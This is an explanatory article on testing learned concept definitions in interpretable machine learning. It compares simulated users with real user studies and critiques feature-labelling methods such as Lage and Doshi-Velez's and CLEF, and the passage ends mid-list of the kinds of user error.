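# Simulated Human Feedback and Real User Studies in Testing Learned Concept Definitions

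## Concepts, human feedback and two ways of testing it

Concept-based machine learning is a branch of interpretable machine learning, which tries to build models whose workings people can follow. A concept-based model first uses the raw data to compute whether certain properties apply to the case, such as "has anxiety" for a patient or "striped chest" for a bird, and then predicts from those properties. A doctor who cannot follow a thousand billing codes can understand, and dispute, a model's output that a patient has anxiety but not insomnia.

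Because only people know what they mean by "anxiety", many of these methods use human feedback during or after training. Researchers can test such a method by recruiting people and recording what they do, or by writing a program that simulates their answers. Researchers often use the program, which is cheaper, but running it cannot show whether people would answer the same way.

### Concepts and their definitions

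The word "concept" has no settled meaning in the field. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) lists several senses, including any notion that language can describe ("fluffy ear"), a meaningful region of an image, and a logical predicate defined by its relations to other predicates. Here, a concept is simply a property that people use to describe cases and that a model computes as a step between raw data and prediction. A concept definition is the rule or classifier that determines whether the concept applies to a given case.

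Some concept definitions are rules that a person can read. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) uses hospital records, in which the raw data for each patient are counts of diagnosis, prescription and procedure codes. It defines each concept as a list of codes, and the concept applies if at least one of them appears in the patient's record. A clinician can read the list and check whether each code belongs.

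Other definitions are trained classifiers. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on knee x-rays that radiologists had annotated for bone spurs, narrowed joint spaces and similar signs. Nobody can read such a network's definition of a bone spur, so one can only compare its outputs with the radiologists' labels.

A definition can also be a direction inside a network already trained for another purpose. Each layer turns an image into a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect photographs of striped things and a batch of random photographs, fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of points, and take the vector perpendicular to the boundary as the definition of "striped". They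 then compute, for each zebra photograph, whether moving its activations slightly along that vector would raise the network's zebra score. The share for which the score would rise measures how much stripes matter to "zebra". Since any random set of pictures also yields a vector, they typically repeat the fit 500 times and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from one half.

### The two-step model

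Write x for the raw data, c for the concept values and y for the label to predict. The model then has two parts:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

The function g contains the concept definitions, and f turns concept values into a prediction. Koh and colleagues call this a concept bottleneck model because x can influence the prediction only through c.

In Lage and Doshi-Velez's version, concept j is 1 if the counts of the codes on its list add up to at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Logistic regression then makes the prediction, ŷ = σ(w·c + b), where w holds one weight per concept, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. One of their tasks was to predict whether a patient with depression would receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of a first antidepressant. Suppose, with invented weights, that the model has two concepts, anxiety (weight 0.9) and insomnia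 (weight 0.4), and that b is −0.5. A patient with two prescriptions for lorazepam, which is on the anxiety list, and nothing from the insomnia list has c = (1, 0), so w·c + b is 0.4 and the predicted probability is 60%. If the clinician knows that the lorazepam was for nerves before an operation and sets anxiety to 0, w·c + b drops to −0.5 and the probability to 38%.

Each of the two steps has its own score. Task accuracy is the share of cases in which the final prediction is right. Concept accuracy is the share in which the computed concept agrees with the reference labels for that concept. A change can raise task accuracy while lowering concept accuracy. In an example from Lage and Doshi-Velez, adding the code "other insomnia" to the anxiety list might improve the prediction of psychiatric outcomes, even though insomnia is not anxiety. Outcome data would not expose the mistake, because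 what belongs to a concept depends on the user's understanding.

Concept accuracy by itself can mislead when few cases have the concept. Take 100 invented patients, 20 of whom have anxiety according to the reference labels:

| | Anxiety | No anxiety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition applies | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Definition does not apply | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Plain accuracy is (16 + 72)/100, or 88%. A useless definition that never applies to anyone would still score 80%. Four other measures show more:

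- Sensitivity is the share of patients with anxiety whom the definition finds: 16/20, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without anxiety whom it leaves out: 72/80, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of those it picks out who really have anxiety: 16/24, or 67%.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, here 85%. The useless definition gets 50%.

Positive predictive value depends on how common the concept is. With the same sensitivity and specificity but only 20 anxious patients in 1,000, the definition would correctly pick out 16 of them and wrongly pick out 98 others, so the value would fall to 14%.

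### What people can tell a model

In feature labelling, a person says whether an input feature belongs to a concept, such as whether a lorazepam code counts towards anxiety. A single answer changes the concept's definition for every patient. Lage and Doshi-Velez built their method on such questions, partly because Raghavan and colleagues had found in an earlier experiment that people label a feature in a fraction of the time they need to label a whole case.

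Instance labelling means judging whether a concept applies to a whole case. A glance may be enough for a photograph, but labelling a patient requires reading the chart. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the work also multiplies with the number of concepts. Of the 123 papers on concept bottleneck models it examined, 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, which has 11,788 images and 312 concepts. Labelling every image for every concept takes about 3.7 million judgements. Some newer methods therefore use language models to do the labelling, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025).

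Concept correction changes a concept's value in a single case after training, as the clinician did with the anxiety value above. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, give the example of a bird whose striped chest the model has missed. The user switches "striped chest" on, and f recomputes the label and gets the species right. The definition in g doesn't change, so the model may well miss the next striped chest too.

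A person can also remove a concept from the model, for instance by setting its weight in f to zero. This affects every case and can make later corrections less useful. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models to sort small drawings of robots into two invented types, and forced the weight of "has knees" to zero in some of them. This raised accuracy before any correction, because the detector recognised knees no better than chance. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 in the models that had kept "has knees", the concept that most often needed correcting.

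### Programs in place of people

A simulated user is a program that gives the feedback a person would otherwise give. It usually takes its answers from an answer key, which is a stored list or set of labels. A simulated user that always follows the key is called an oracle. Koh and colleagues used an oracle to replace predicted concept values with the recorded ones, and warned that their results on birds were optimistic because they assumed experts who make no mistakes. A researcher can relax that assumption by having the program answer wrongly at a chosen rate. Another option is to have a language model generate answers from the case instead of a key, but then the researcher doesn't set the error rate in advance.

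Skirzyński and colleagues ran all three on the robots. Their simulated expert was right 80% of the time on every concept, and the language model was right about 80% of the time overall. Yet the standard concept bottleneck model recovered 42% of the gain from perfect corrections when the expert corrected it, and only 11% when the language model did. The language model's errors were concentrated on the knees, where it did no better than guessing. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for that concept, the gains swapped too. An error rate is therefore of little use unless one knows which questions the errors fall on, and there is no reason to think that people spread their mistakes evenly, as the simulated expert did.

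Cost is the most obvious reason to simulate participants. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, note that the cost of recruiting and paying people limits most user studies to a handful of explanation methods, often chosen because they are popular. Their simulated participants are models trained on the information a real participant would see, and they give no feedback to another model. Their accuracy on the study's questions shows whether that information could help anyone answer. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared this approach with a real study of fraud analysts, and in both, none of the explanations did better than showing no explanation. That is mildly encouraging, though agreement on a null result is a weak test of the simulation. Chen and colleagues intend the simulation to help design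 human studies, not to replace them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also describes replacement as unrealistic for now, since cognitive biases and other factors also shape human decisions.

Simulation also allows repetition and a fair comparison. Lage and Doshi-Velez ran their experiment from 25 random starting points on each of two datasets, whereas a person who went through the same questions 25 times would remember the earlier rounds. They could also use the same answer key to test a rival method that asks about whole cases instead of features. The key gave them a known right answer, which a participant's private idea of anxiety cannot provide. But because the key supplies both the feedback and the standard for scoring the result, high concept accuracy shows that the method recovered the key, not whether anyone would have given those answers.

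Descriptions of such experiments as "realistic" can therefore refer to the data, to the concepts or to the behaviour of the user, and one may be real while the others are not:

| Study | Data | Concepts | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and Doshi-Velez | Real restaurant reviews and hospital records | Written by the researchers, with a psychiatrist's advice for the hospital data | Oracle |
| Koh and colleagues | Real x-rays and bird photographs | Annotated by people | Oracle |
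| Skirzyński and colleagues (robots) | Generated drawings | Mostly set by the researchers, some chosen or labelled by machine | Oracle, oracle with errors, language model |
| Bogani and colleagues | Real emails and bird photographs | Six per task, from the datasets' annotations | 705 people |

It is easy to read "real clinical data" in an abstract and miss that a program gave the answers.

### Levels of evaluation, and how often people take part

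The usual way to rank such evidence comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They distinguish three levels:

- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It scores a method on a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as how few features a model uses.
- Human-grounded evaluation puts real people, often laypeople, on a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, or predict a model's output from an explanation and an input.
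- Application-grounded evaluation puts the intended users on the real task or a part of it: doctors diagnosing patients, say.

Tests with simulated users belong to the level of evaluation that involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most suitable once human experiments have validated the simulated user, and possibly also when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical. Immaturity can reasonably justify a simulated user in the first paper on a new method, but this justification weakens as years pass without anyone checking the simulated user against people.

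Such checks are uncommon in explainability research. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), the most recent count, covers 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS and ICML in 2023 and 2024, and ICLR in 2024 and 2025). About 11% of the papers claimed a study with real users, and 4% claimed a simulated one. User studies were more common in smaller samples from 2025, at about 19% of papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and 20% from ACL, a language-processing conference. Concept-based explanation was the most common topic in the main sample, at 31%.

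After a keyword search of the abstracts, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked out the papers that were really about explainability and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The researchers checked only 25 of its answers by hand, barely more than one per question, and agreed with 88%, so the 11% is best treated as approximate. That figure is also based on what the papers claim, regardless of the quality of their studies.

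Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report an earlier and much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers in the publication database Scopus, narrowed them to 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and had three people score each of those. Only 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation with people, and 13 of these did not report how many people took part. The filter excluded papers that mentioned a user study only in the main text, so 0.7% is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate. Suh and colleagues reckon that the share would be only 7% even if the true count were ten times higher.

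## Learning a concept definition from yes-or-no answers about features

Lage and Doshi-Velez designed their method for a clinician who wants a model to recognise anxiety. The clinician can easily name one or two relevant codes, such as generalised anxiety disorder, but would struggle to recall every relevant sedative and rarer diagnosis among the 989 codes. The program looks for the rest and proposes candidates one at a time, and the clinician only has to answer yes or no. In every experiment that compared the method with others, another program gave those answers.

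### From a seed to a list

The definition is the rule described earlier: a concept applies to a patient if at least one code on its list appears in the record. Lage and Doshi-Velez store the lists in a table A, where A_ij is 1 if feature i is on the list for concept j and 0 otherwise. Learning the definitions means filling in this table. They want the most accurate predictions possible under three constraints:

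maximise accuracy(f(g(x)), y), subject to: f is interpretable, g is interpretable, g is intuitive

A logistic regression with a few weights is readable enough for f, and a list of codes is readable enough for g. Whether g is intuitive depends on what the user means by "anxiety", and no dataset records that meaning. Lage and Doshi-Velez therefore count g as intuitive if the user accepts every feature-concept pairing in the table.

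The table fills up in a loop:

1. The user names one seed feature for each concept, and the program fits the logistic regression to the concepts as the seeds define them.
2. The program proposes a feature for the first concept.
3. If the user accepts, the program adds the feature to the list and refits the regression. If the user rejects it, the list stays as it was. The program records the answer either way and never repeats the question.
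4. After a fixed number of proposals, ten in the experiments, the program moves to the next concept. Finishing one concept at a time spares the user from switching back and forth.

The candidate features include a dummy that changes nothing. When the program selects the dummy, it has found no feature worth asking about, so it doesn't ask the user a question. The loop never removes features, so a list can only grow.

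### Choosing what to ask

A useful proposal has to improve the prediction and also stand a good chance of acceptance. The program computes a score for each.

For the predictiveness score, it temporarily adds feature i to the list for concept j, recomputes the concept for every case, and measures how often the model's predictions are right:

s_pred(i, j) = accuracy(y, f(g(x))), computed with A_ij set to 1

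The regression weights stay fixed during this test because refitting them for every candidate would take too long. Each proposal then took about two seconds on the restaurant data. Used alone, this score would put "other insomnia" on the anxiety list.

The intuitiveness score estimates whether the user will say yes. It comes from a technique in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003) for spreading a few known labels over many unlabelled items. The technique links items according to similarity and favours labellings in which similar items get similar labels. Here the items are features, and the labels are the user's answers, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The similarity J of two codes is roughly the number of patients who have both, divided by the number who have at least one. If 100 patients have the code for lorazepam, 80 have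 the code for clonazepam and 30 have both, J is 30/150, or 0.2. Lage and Doshi-Velez reason that doctors use synonymous codes more or less interchangeably over a patient's history, so such codes should appear in the same records.

An earlier workshop paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, which Lage and Doshi-Velez also published in 2020, gives the score as

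s_intuit(i, j) = (1/Z) · exp(−½ Σ J(i, i′) · (a_ij − a_i′j)²)

The sum runs over the features i′ that already have an answer for concept j. The recorded answer is a_i′j, and a_ij is the answer whose probability the program is computing. Z is a normalising constant. Each disagreement with a similar feature makes the exponent more negative and the answer less likely.

The formula becomes simpler if Z makes the probabilities of yes and no add up to 1. Let S be the candidate's total similarity to accepted features and R its total similarity to rejected ones. A yes disagrees only with the rejected features and a no only with the accepted ones, so

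P(yes) = σ((S − R)/2)

where σ is the same function that turns the regression's output into a probability. A candidate that resembles accepted features more than rejected ones gets a probability above one half.

The later, longer paper omits the minus sign and Z. As printed, its formula would give the highest scores to features that resemble rejected ones. This is almost certainly a misprint, because a variant that used only the intuitiveness score had more proposals accepted than any other. Before the first question, the program also counts each seed as a yes for its own concept and a no for all the others, although a later proposal may still put one feature on two lists.

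To combine the scores, the program keeps the 5% of features that rank highest on predictiveness, about 61 words in the restaurant data or 49 codes in the hospital data, and proposes the most intuitive of them. Lage and Doshi-Velez fixed the 5% in advance because they had no spare set of concepts to tune it on. Because of this cutoff, the program may never propose a feature that plainly belongs to a concept but doesn't help the prediction. Its definition of "anxiety" covers the features that are useful for predicting prescriptions, which may be only part of what a psychiatrist means by the word.

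### A toy example

Lage and Doshi-Velez built a small artificial dataset in which neither score is enough. It has 10,000 cases, and its features come in pairs. Both features in a pair copy the same hidden yes-or-no variable, which is "yes" in a quarter of the cases, and each copy is wrong 5% of the time.

The concept to be learned contains two yellow features and two green features. The yellow features are unrelated to the green ones, much as type 1 and type 2 diabetes affect separate groups of patients. Two cyan features belong to a different concept that has the same effect on the label, as insomnia might have the same effect as anxiety. The user has started the concept with one yellow feature.

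A program with only the intuitiveness score first proposes the other yellow feature, which nearly always agrees with the seed. It then has to choose arbitrarily, because the green and cyan features are equally unlike anything accepted so far. A program with only the predictiveness score starts with a green feature, which adds the most new cases. It then proposes both cyan features, since they predict the label just as well, and proposes the second green feature only after both cyan ones are rejected.

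With both scores, one rejection is enough. The recipe for the data implies a similarity of about 0.71 within a pair and 0.16 between pairs. Suppose that the user has accepted the yellow seed and one green feature and has rejected one cyan feature. For the second green feature, S is 0.71 + 0.16 and R is 0.16, so P(yes) is 59%. For the second cyan feature, S is 0.16 + 0.16 and R is 0.71, and P(yes) is 45%. (The seeds of other concepts lower both figures about equally.) The program therefore prefers the green one. With four proposals per concept, averaged over 20 freshly generated datasets, the results were:

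| Score used | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Predictiveness only | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| Intuitiveness only | 89.2% | 85.8% |

Real data showed much smaller differences. In the workshop paper, combining both scores gave a concept accuracy of 80.6% on restaurants and 81.1% on patients, while the intuitiveness score alone did as well or slightly better, with 81.3% and 81.2%. In the later experiments, the combination had the highest concept accuracy for restaurants and matched or beat the alternatives for patients. Combining the scores has a clearer benefit for the user, who sees fewer pointless proposals than with predictiveness alone. Even so, the simulated user in the workshop experiments accepted only about 5 words from up to 30 proposals on the restaurant data and about 20 codes from up to 70 on the hospital data, so a real user would reject most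 proposals.

### The simulated user and its lists

The restaurant data come from Yelp, a review site, and cover 7,496 restaurants and 1,228 words. The task is to predict from the words in a restaurant's reviews whether it averages at least four stars or at most two. The hospital data cover 9,802 patients with depression, and the task is the antipsychotic prediction described earlier. Lage and Doshi-Velez balanced the classes in both datasets, so guessing would be right half the time.

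Neither dataset includes concepts, so the first author, Lage, wrote them, with input from domain experts for the hospital data, and compiled a list of features for each. The restaurant concepts are "mention of service" (23 words, such as "waiter" and "refill"), "positive ambiance" (16, such as "cozy") and "positive food texture" (9, such as "crispy"). The hospital concepts are anxiety (11 codes), addiction (13), hospital or emergency visits (19) and female gender (about 70). Lage and Doshi-Velez deleted the recorded gender, which a real application would keep, so that the program would have to reconstruct it from other codes, such as those for pregnancy care and mammograms.

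The simulated user accepts a proposed feature if it is on the list for that concept and rejects it otherwise. It applies the same rule to borderline codes, and its answers do not become less reliable over a long series of questions.

### How the method scored

Lage and Doshi-Velez compared the method with two others that learn concepts from feedback. In the instance-labelling method, the simulated user says whether a concept applies to a whole restaurant or patient, and the program fits a sparse classifier for each concept. It starts by treating every case that contains the seed as a positive example and adds one random negative example.

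The other competing method is an anchor topic model developed by Lund and colleagues. It treats each document as a mixture of topics, each with its own word frequencies. An anchor is a word that can occur in only one topic and therefore identifies that topic. The simulated user indicates whether a proposed word should be an anchor for a given concept.

All three methods got ten answers per concept, and each ran from 25 randomly drawn sets of seeds. The comparison also included models that use no concepts. These results are for restaurants and patients that the programs had not seen in training:

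| Method | Restaurants: task | Restaurants: concept | Patients: task | Patients: concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature labelling | 78.0% | 70.7% | 60.6% | 77.8% |
| Instance labelling | 75.3% | 61.2% | 58.1% | 59.8% |
| Anchor topic model | 81.1% | 59.6% | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Sparse logistic regression on raw features | 69.6% | – | 58.8% | – |
| Neural network | 90.9% | – | 63.5% | – |
| Random forest | 93.5% | – | 67.0% | – |

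Feature labelling's concept accuracy was higher than the next-best method's by about 10 points on restaurants and 13 on patients. Its task accuracy was higher than instance labelling's but no better than the topic model's. The uninterpretable models predicted better than all the concept methods. Feature labelling scored 15.5 points below the random forest on restaurants and 6.4 below it on patients. Guessing scores 50% on the patient task, so the 6.4-point gap is more than a third of the random forest's improvement over guessing.

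The sparse logistic regression is a weak baseline because it could use only about as many raw features as there were concepts, three or four. The workshop paper included a stronger baseline that used 27 words or 61 codes, about as many as the proposals the user could have received. It scored 76.4% on restaurants and 64.1% on patients, against 75.6% and 60.4% for the concept method in the same experiment, so a plain list of weighted codes predicted prescriptions better. The concept model gives a clinician less to read, but only a study with real people can show whether that justifies a score nearly four points lower.

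### What the answer key settles in advance

The simulated user's lists also serve as the key for measuring concept accuracy, and this alone determines part of the result. The simulated user accepts only features on the key's list, so the learned list is always a subset of it. Any patient who has a code on the learned list therefore also has one on the key's list. This guarantees 100% specificity and positive predictive value before the experiment starts, and the only possible errors are missed cases.

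Lage and Doshi-Velez print the definitions from the restaurant run with the highest concept accuracy alongside those of the rival methods. For food texture, the topic model's top five words included "fruit" and "vegas", and the instance-labelling method's included "macdonalds" and "perhaps". The feature-labelling method had "juicy", "moist" and "creamy", all of them relevant "by design" because a program checked each word against the list that defines relevance. If a person had answered instead and said yes to "rich" or "fruit", the definition would have included those words too.

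The same run, the best of 25, shows how much a definition can miss. Its definition of "mention of service" was a single word, "reservation". Every list starts with one feature and never shrinks, so that word must be the seed, and the proposals for this concept had added nothing. If a review complains about the waiter at length but never mentions a reservation, the model labels it as not mentioning service. The hospital lists did better in this respect, as the finished definitions applied to more than twice as many patients as the seeds.

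Plain accuracy also depends on how common a concept is, which Lage and Doshi-Velez don't report. The concepts in the restaurant data may be very common. The vocabulary contains only words that occur in the reviews of 10% to 25% of restaurants. If each word occurred in just 10% of restaurants, independently of the others, 61% of restaurants would have at least one of the nine texture words and 91% would have at least one of the 23 service words. The average for the three concepts would be 78%. Restaurants with many reviews tend to contain many of the words, which lowers these shares, but many words occur in more than 10% of restaurants, which raises them. A definition that applied to every restaurant might therefore well have matched the method's 70.7% accuracy. Balanced accuracy would have shown whether the method did better than such a definition.

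The key has the same form as the definitions the method learns, so the method could, at least in principle, get a perfect score. The competing methods had to approximate an "any of these words" rule with weighted sums or topic frequencies. The method loses this advantage if a psychiatrist's idea of anxiety isn't a list of codes any one of which is enough. The patient who took lorazepam before an operation is already a case where one code isn't enough.

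One of the workshop experiments gives some idea of how much the answers contributed. It replaced the simulated user with one that accepts every proposal:

| | Restaurants: task | Restaurants: concept | Patients: task | Patients: concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the key | 75.6% | 80.6% | 60.4% | 81.1% |
| Yes to everything | 85.4% | 75.9% | 64.8% | 63.4% |

On the hospital data, answers from the key raised concept accuracy by almost 18 points, and without them the method did worse than the topic model. This is good evidence that the feedback mattered there. On the restaurant data, the answers added less than 5 points, and a user who approved everything still scored slightly higher than the better of two instance-labelling variants, which reached 73.9%. The method's lead on the restaurant data therefore depends little on the quality of the feedback. In both domains, approving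 everything led to better predictions, so task accuracy could not be used to detect a user who was approving too much. The next section covers users who make occasional mistakes.

### Seeds, manual lists and the cost of an answer

When a concept has almost no weight in the regression, adding a feature to it hardly changes any prediction, so the predictiveness score doesn't separate good candidates from bad ones. Lage and Doshi-Velez therefore accepted seeds from the lists only if they gave each concept enough weight, and dropped several features that often failed this test. They argue that anyone using the method would check the seeds first. This is reasonable, and a program could do the checking. But the results then apply to a user who has already found a predictive concept and a predictive code for it, and don't show how often a clinician's first idea would pass.

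Lage and Doshi-Velez also tested whether users could do as well by writing the lists without help, which they simulated by drawing features at random from the key. On the restaurant data, random drawing never reached the method's task accuracy. On the hospital data, it took up to about 50 features per concept to reach it, and they conclude that manual curation requires much more effort. But no expert would choose features at random. A psychiatrist listing signs of anxiety would begin with the common and telling ones, and might write down six in the time it takes to answer ten proposals.

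The figure of 50 also depends heavily on the list for female gender. The lists for anxiety, addiction and hospital visits run out after 11, 13 and 19 codes, so from the twentieth draw onwards only the female-gender list was still growing, and a real application would read gender straight from the record. In the workshop paper, which used more hospital concepts and a different way of finding predictive features, random drawing caught up after only four codes per concept, or five words. Because the result changed from 4 to 50 between two versions of the same work, it is weak evidence of how long a clinician would need.

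Other design choices worked against the method. Whenever the simulated user rejected an anchor word, the topic model made it the anchor of a new, irrelevant topic, but only if the word didn't belong to another concept according to the key. Nobody could check this in practice, as Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge. The help seems to have made little difference, since a second variant without this check had about the same concept accuracy, 61% on restaurants and 64% on patients.

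Counting answers instead of minutes also favoured instance labelling. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, timed people sorting documents by topic and found that labelling a feature took a fifth as long as labelling a document. At that rate, ten answers about features take as long as two about whole cases. Reading a patient's chart takes longer than reading a news story, so feature labelling may save even more time in a hospital, although a drug code may also need more thought than a word. Comparing the methods by time would probably have widened the gap in concept accuracy, but it requires timing real people.

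Raghavan and colleagues also distinguished between an "oracle", which gives near-perfect feedback, and a "teacher", who is a real person, whereas the simulated user merges the two. An oracle would mark "ct" as a useful word for recognising news about company earnings, but a teacher who didn't realise that it stands for "cents" might reject it. The researchers measured what an oracle could achieve and then tested how close people came.

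Lage and Doshi-Velez describe their simulations as realistic but say they did not test "extensively with users"; the workshop paper adds only an interview with one psychiatrist. They leave open how well lists of features can capture concepts in a variety of domains, and how accurately people can give the yes-or-no answers that the algorithm needs. They point out that a user might find a feature intuitive and accept it even though it makes the definition a worse match for what the user means by the concept.

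This possibility undermines the definition of "intuitive" that the method relies on, because what people accept may differ from what they mean. The simulated user can't reveal such a difference, because the list of features it accepts also defines what the concept means. Lage and Doshi-Velez write that their approach "aligns much better with the user's intuitive representation", but this user is simulated from a list that one of them wrote.

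### The same loop for predicting deaths

*Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality* (Elshawi and Al-Mallah, 2022) adapts the loop to a different purpose. Its method, CLEF, keeps an existing uninterpretable model and explains its predictions one patient at a time. The model is a random forest that estimates the risk of death within ten years for people who took a treadmill stress test at hospitals in the Detroit area. The data cover 34,212 patients, 3,921 of whom died, and have only 43 attributes, such as blood pressure, diabetes and statin use.

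To explain one prediction, CLEF draws 1,000 patients from the training data and gives more weight to those who resemble the patient in question. It then learns concept definitions and a small model on top of them, either a logistic regression or a shallow decision tree, which should reproduce the random forest's predictions for these patients. The questions to the user are the same as before: does "insulin" belong to "diabetes"? The predictiveness score now measures how faithfully the small model imitates the random forest. Instead of keeping the top 5%, CLEF looks for candidates that no other candidate beats on both scores at once. (The intuitiveness formula appears with the same missing minus sign.)

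The finished explanation also shows which change would reverse the prediction. The tree classified one patient as high risk because of hypertension, obesity and abnormal blood lipids, but would have classified them as low risk without the lipid problem.

The test closely followed Lage and Doshi-Velez. Al-Mallah, who works at a heart centre, compiled feature lists for five concepts. A simulated user considered seven proposed features per concept and accepted those on the list. Concept accuracy was 98%, against 85% for instance labelling. The small model agreed with the random forest on 87% or 88% of patients, depending on its form, compared with 77% for instance labelling and 67% for a logistic regression on the raw attributes.

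A clinician's lists make a better answer key than a computer scientist's, but 98% is less impressive than it looks. The fitness list has two features, obesity/diabetes has five and hypertension has seven. One seed and seven proposals are enough to complete any of these, and there are only 43 attributes to search. The fifth concept, "cardiometabolic", combines the obesity/diabetes and lipid lists, so it applies whenever either does and adds no information. Lage and Doshi-Velez gave their program a harder task, which was to find up to 70 codes among 989 with ten proposals.

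Using a simulated user also hides how many questions a real user would have to answer. As Elshawi and Al-Mallah describe it, the algorithm learns the definitions again for each patient, from the sample around that patient. With five concepts and seven proposals for each, every explanation requires 35 questions. The test set contains about 6,800 patients, so the program answered roughly 240,000 questions. A hospital could store and reuse a clinician's answers, but the description of the method doesn't include this step, and researchers have no reason to add it when a program answers the questions.

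One of the CLEF experiments included human participants. Elshawi and Al-Mallah altered the data so that diabetes, diabetes medication and insulin appeared to protect patients from dying, and trained one random forest on the altered data and another on the original. They asked 30 postgraduate students to find the bias by comparing explanations of the two models, and 25 gave valid responses. All 25 noticed the bias in CLEF's display of five concepts, and 80% noticed it in a display of nine raw features from a logistic regression. The difference favors CLEF but amounts to only five people.

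The students read finished explanations and did not name seeds or accept or reject features, so the study is evidence about how useful concepts are once someone has defined them. Elshawi and Al-Mallah nevertheless conclude from the simulated results that their approach matches clinicians' intuitive concepts much better than the rival. Like Lage and Doshi-Velez, they add that they did not test it extensively with people, and warn that in some domains users may find it very hard to name concepts and say which features belong to them.

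## A psychiatrist's answers, and what mistaken answers do to a definition

The workshop paper on the method, *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, reports one session in which a practising psychiatrist, rather than the simulated user, answered questions from an earlier version of the program. For two of the three concepts, the psychiatrist accepted only codes that the simulated user would have accepted. For the third, "overweight", the simulated user would have rejected every code the psychiatrist added.

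### The interview

The task was again antipsychotic prediction. The psychiatrist and the researchers agreed beforehand on three concepts (insomnia, anxiety and overweight), each starting from one diagnosis code. They met over Zoom because of the pandemic. Lage explained what the system was for and how a list of codes defines a concept, then let the psychiatrist practise on a shortened task.

In the main task, a command-line tool proposed up to ten codes per concept. The psychiatrist could accept a code, reject it or assign it to one of the other concepts, an option the simulated user didn't have. Lage then asked the psychiatrist how difficult it had been to answer, how relevant the suggestions seemed and whether they had led to any new insights.

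The psychiatrist said most answers were "almost instantaneous because it fits a mental model". The exceptions were codes that clearly go along with a concept but may not be "close enough" to count as part of it, such as "group psychotherapy" for anxiety and "type II diabetes" for overweight. Many of the proposals for insomnia were irrelevant, including "other dyschromia", a disorder of skin colour. The psychiatrist didn't mind, and expected the system to explore. Other proposals followed sensibly from earlier answers. After the psychiatrist accepted clonazepam for anxiety, the system suggested lorazepam, a drug of the same family.

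The paper prints the finished lists, and its appendix prints the simulated user's key. It doesn't compare the two, but the comparison is easy to make:

| Concept | Starting code | Codes the psychiatrist added | Added codes that are in the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | Other insomnia | Trazodone | 1 of 1 |
| Anxiety | Generalised anxiety | Unspecified anxiety, lorazepam, clonazepam, alprazolam | 4 of 4 |
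| Overweight | Unspecified obesity | High blood lipids, a glucose test, two codes for type II diabetes, glyburide (a diabetes drug) | 0 of 5 |

The key for overweight contains only obesity, abnormal weight gain and dietary counselling. It isn't obvious whether this list or the one from the interview is better, since a practising psychiatrist also advised on the key. But under the interview list, a thin patient who once had a glucose test counts as overweight.

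The program may have steered the psychiatrist towards such codes, since it proposes codes that improve the prediction. In the finished model, the concept "overweight" has a weight of −0.231, so it lowers the predicted chance of an antipsychotic. Several of these drugs cause weight gain and raise blood sugar, and doctors may well hesitate to give them to people with diabetes. If that is why the diabetes codes improved the prediction, a clinician who reads "overweight" in the model's output will misunderstand why the predicted chance is lower.

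The psychiatrist's list also treats two comparable drugs differently. After high blood lipids were added to the list, the program suggested pravastatin, which lowers cholesterol. Pravastatin isn't in the finished model, but glyburide, the corresponding drug for diabetes, is. The psychiatrist may have had a good reason for the distinction. Asking about both drugs again a week later would have shown whether the answers were stable.

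This single interview shows that a clinician can get through the questions and put up with irrelevant ones, and that hard cases can turn up within thirty proposals. It gives no error rate, because nobody recorded which patients the psychiatrist would call overweight. It also can't show whether a second psychiatrist would have agreed, or whether labelling whole patients would have worked better. The psychiatrist had experience evaluating machine-learning models, which most clinicians lack. The psychiatrist also gave an opinion of the suggestions to a developer of the system, which may have encouraged politeness.

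### Slips, disagreements and sincere mistakes

A real user can depart from the oracle in at least three ways, and each calls for a different check:

- **Slips.** A clinician who knows that lorazepam counts towards anxiety presses the wrong key. Asking again would usually catch this. A researcher can simulate it by flipping a share of the answers at random.
- **Disagreement between experts.** One psychiatrist counts group psychotherapy as a sign of anxiety and another doesn't, and both have thought about it. Each may get a definition that suits them, and the trouble starts when one has to use the other's. Simulating this takes a separate key for each expert.
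- **Sincere acceptances that make the definition worse.** A clinician believes that type II diabetes belongs with overweight and would say so again tomorrow. Colleagues might agree. Yet the same clinician, looking at the patients whom the code adds, would say that many of them are not overweight.

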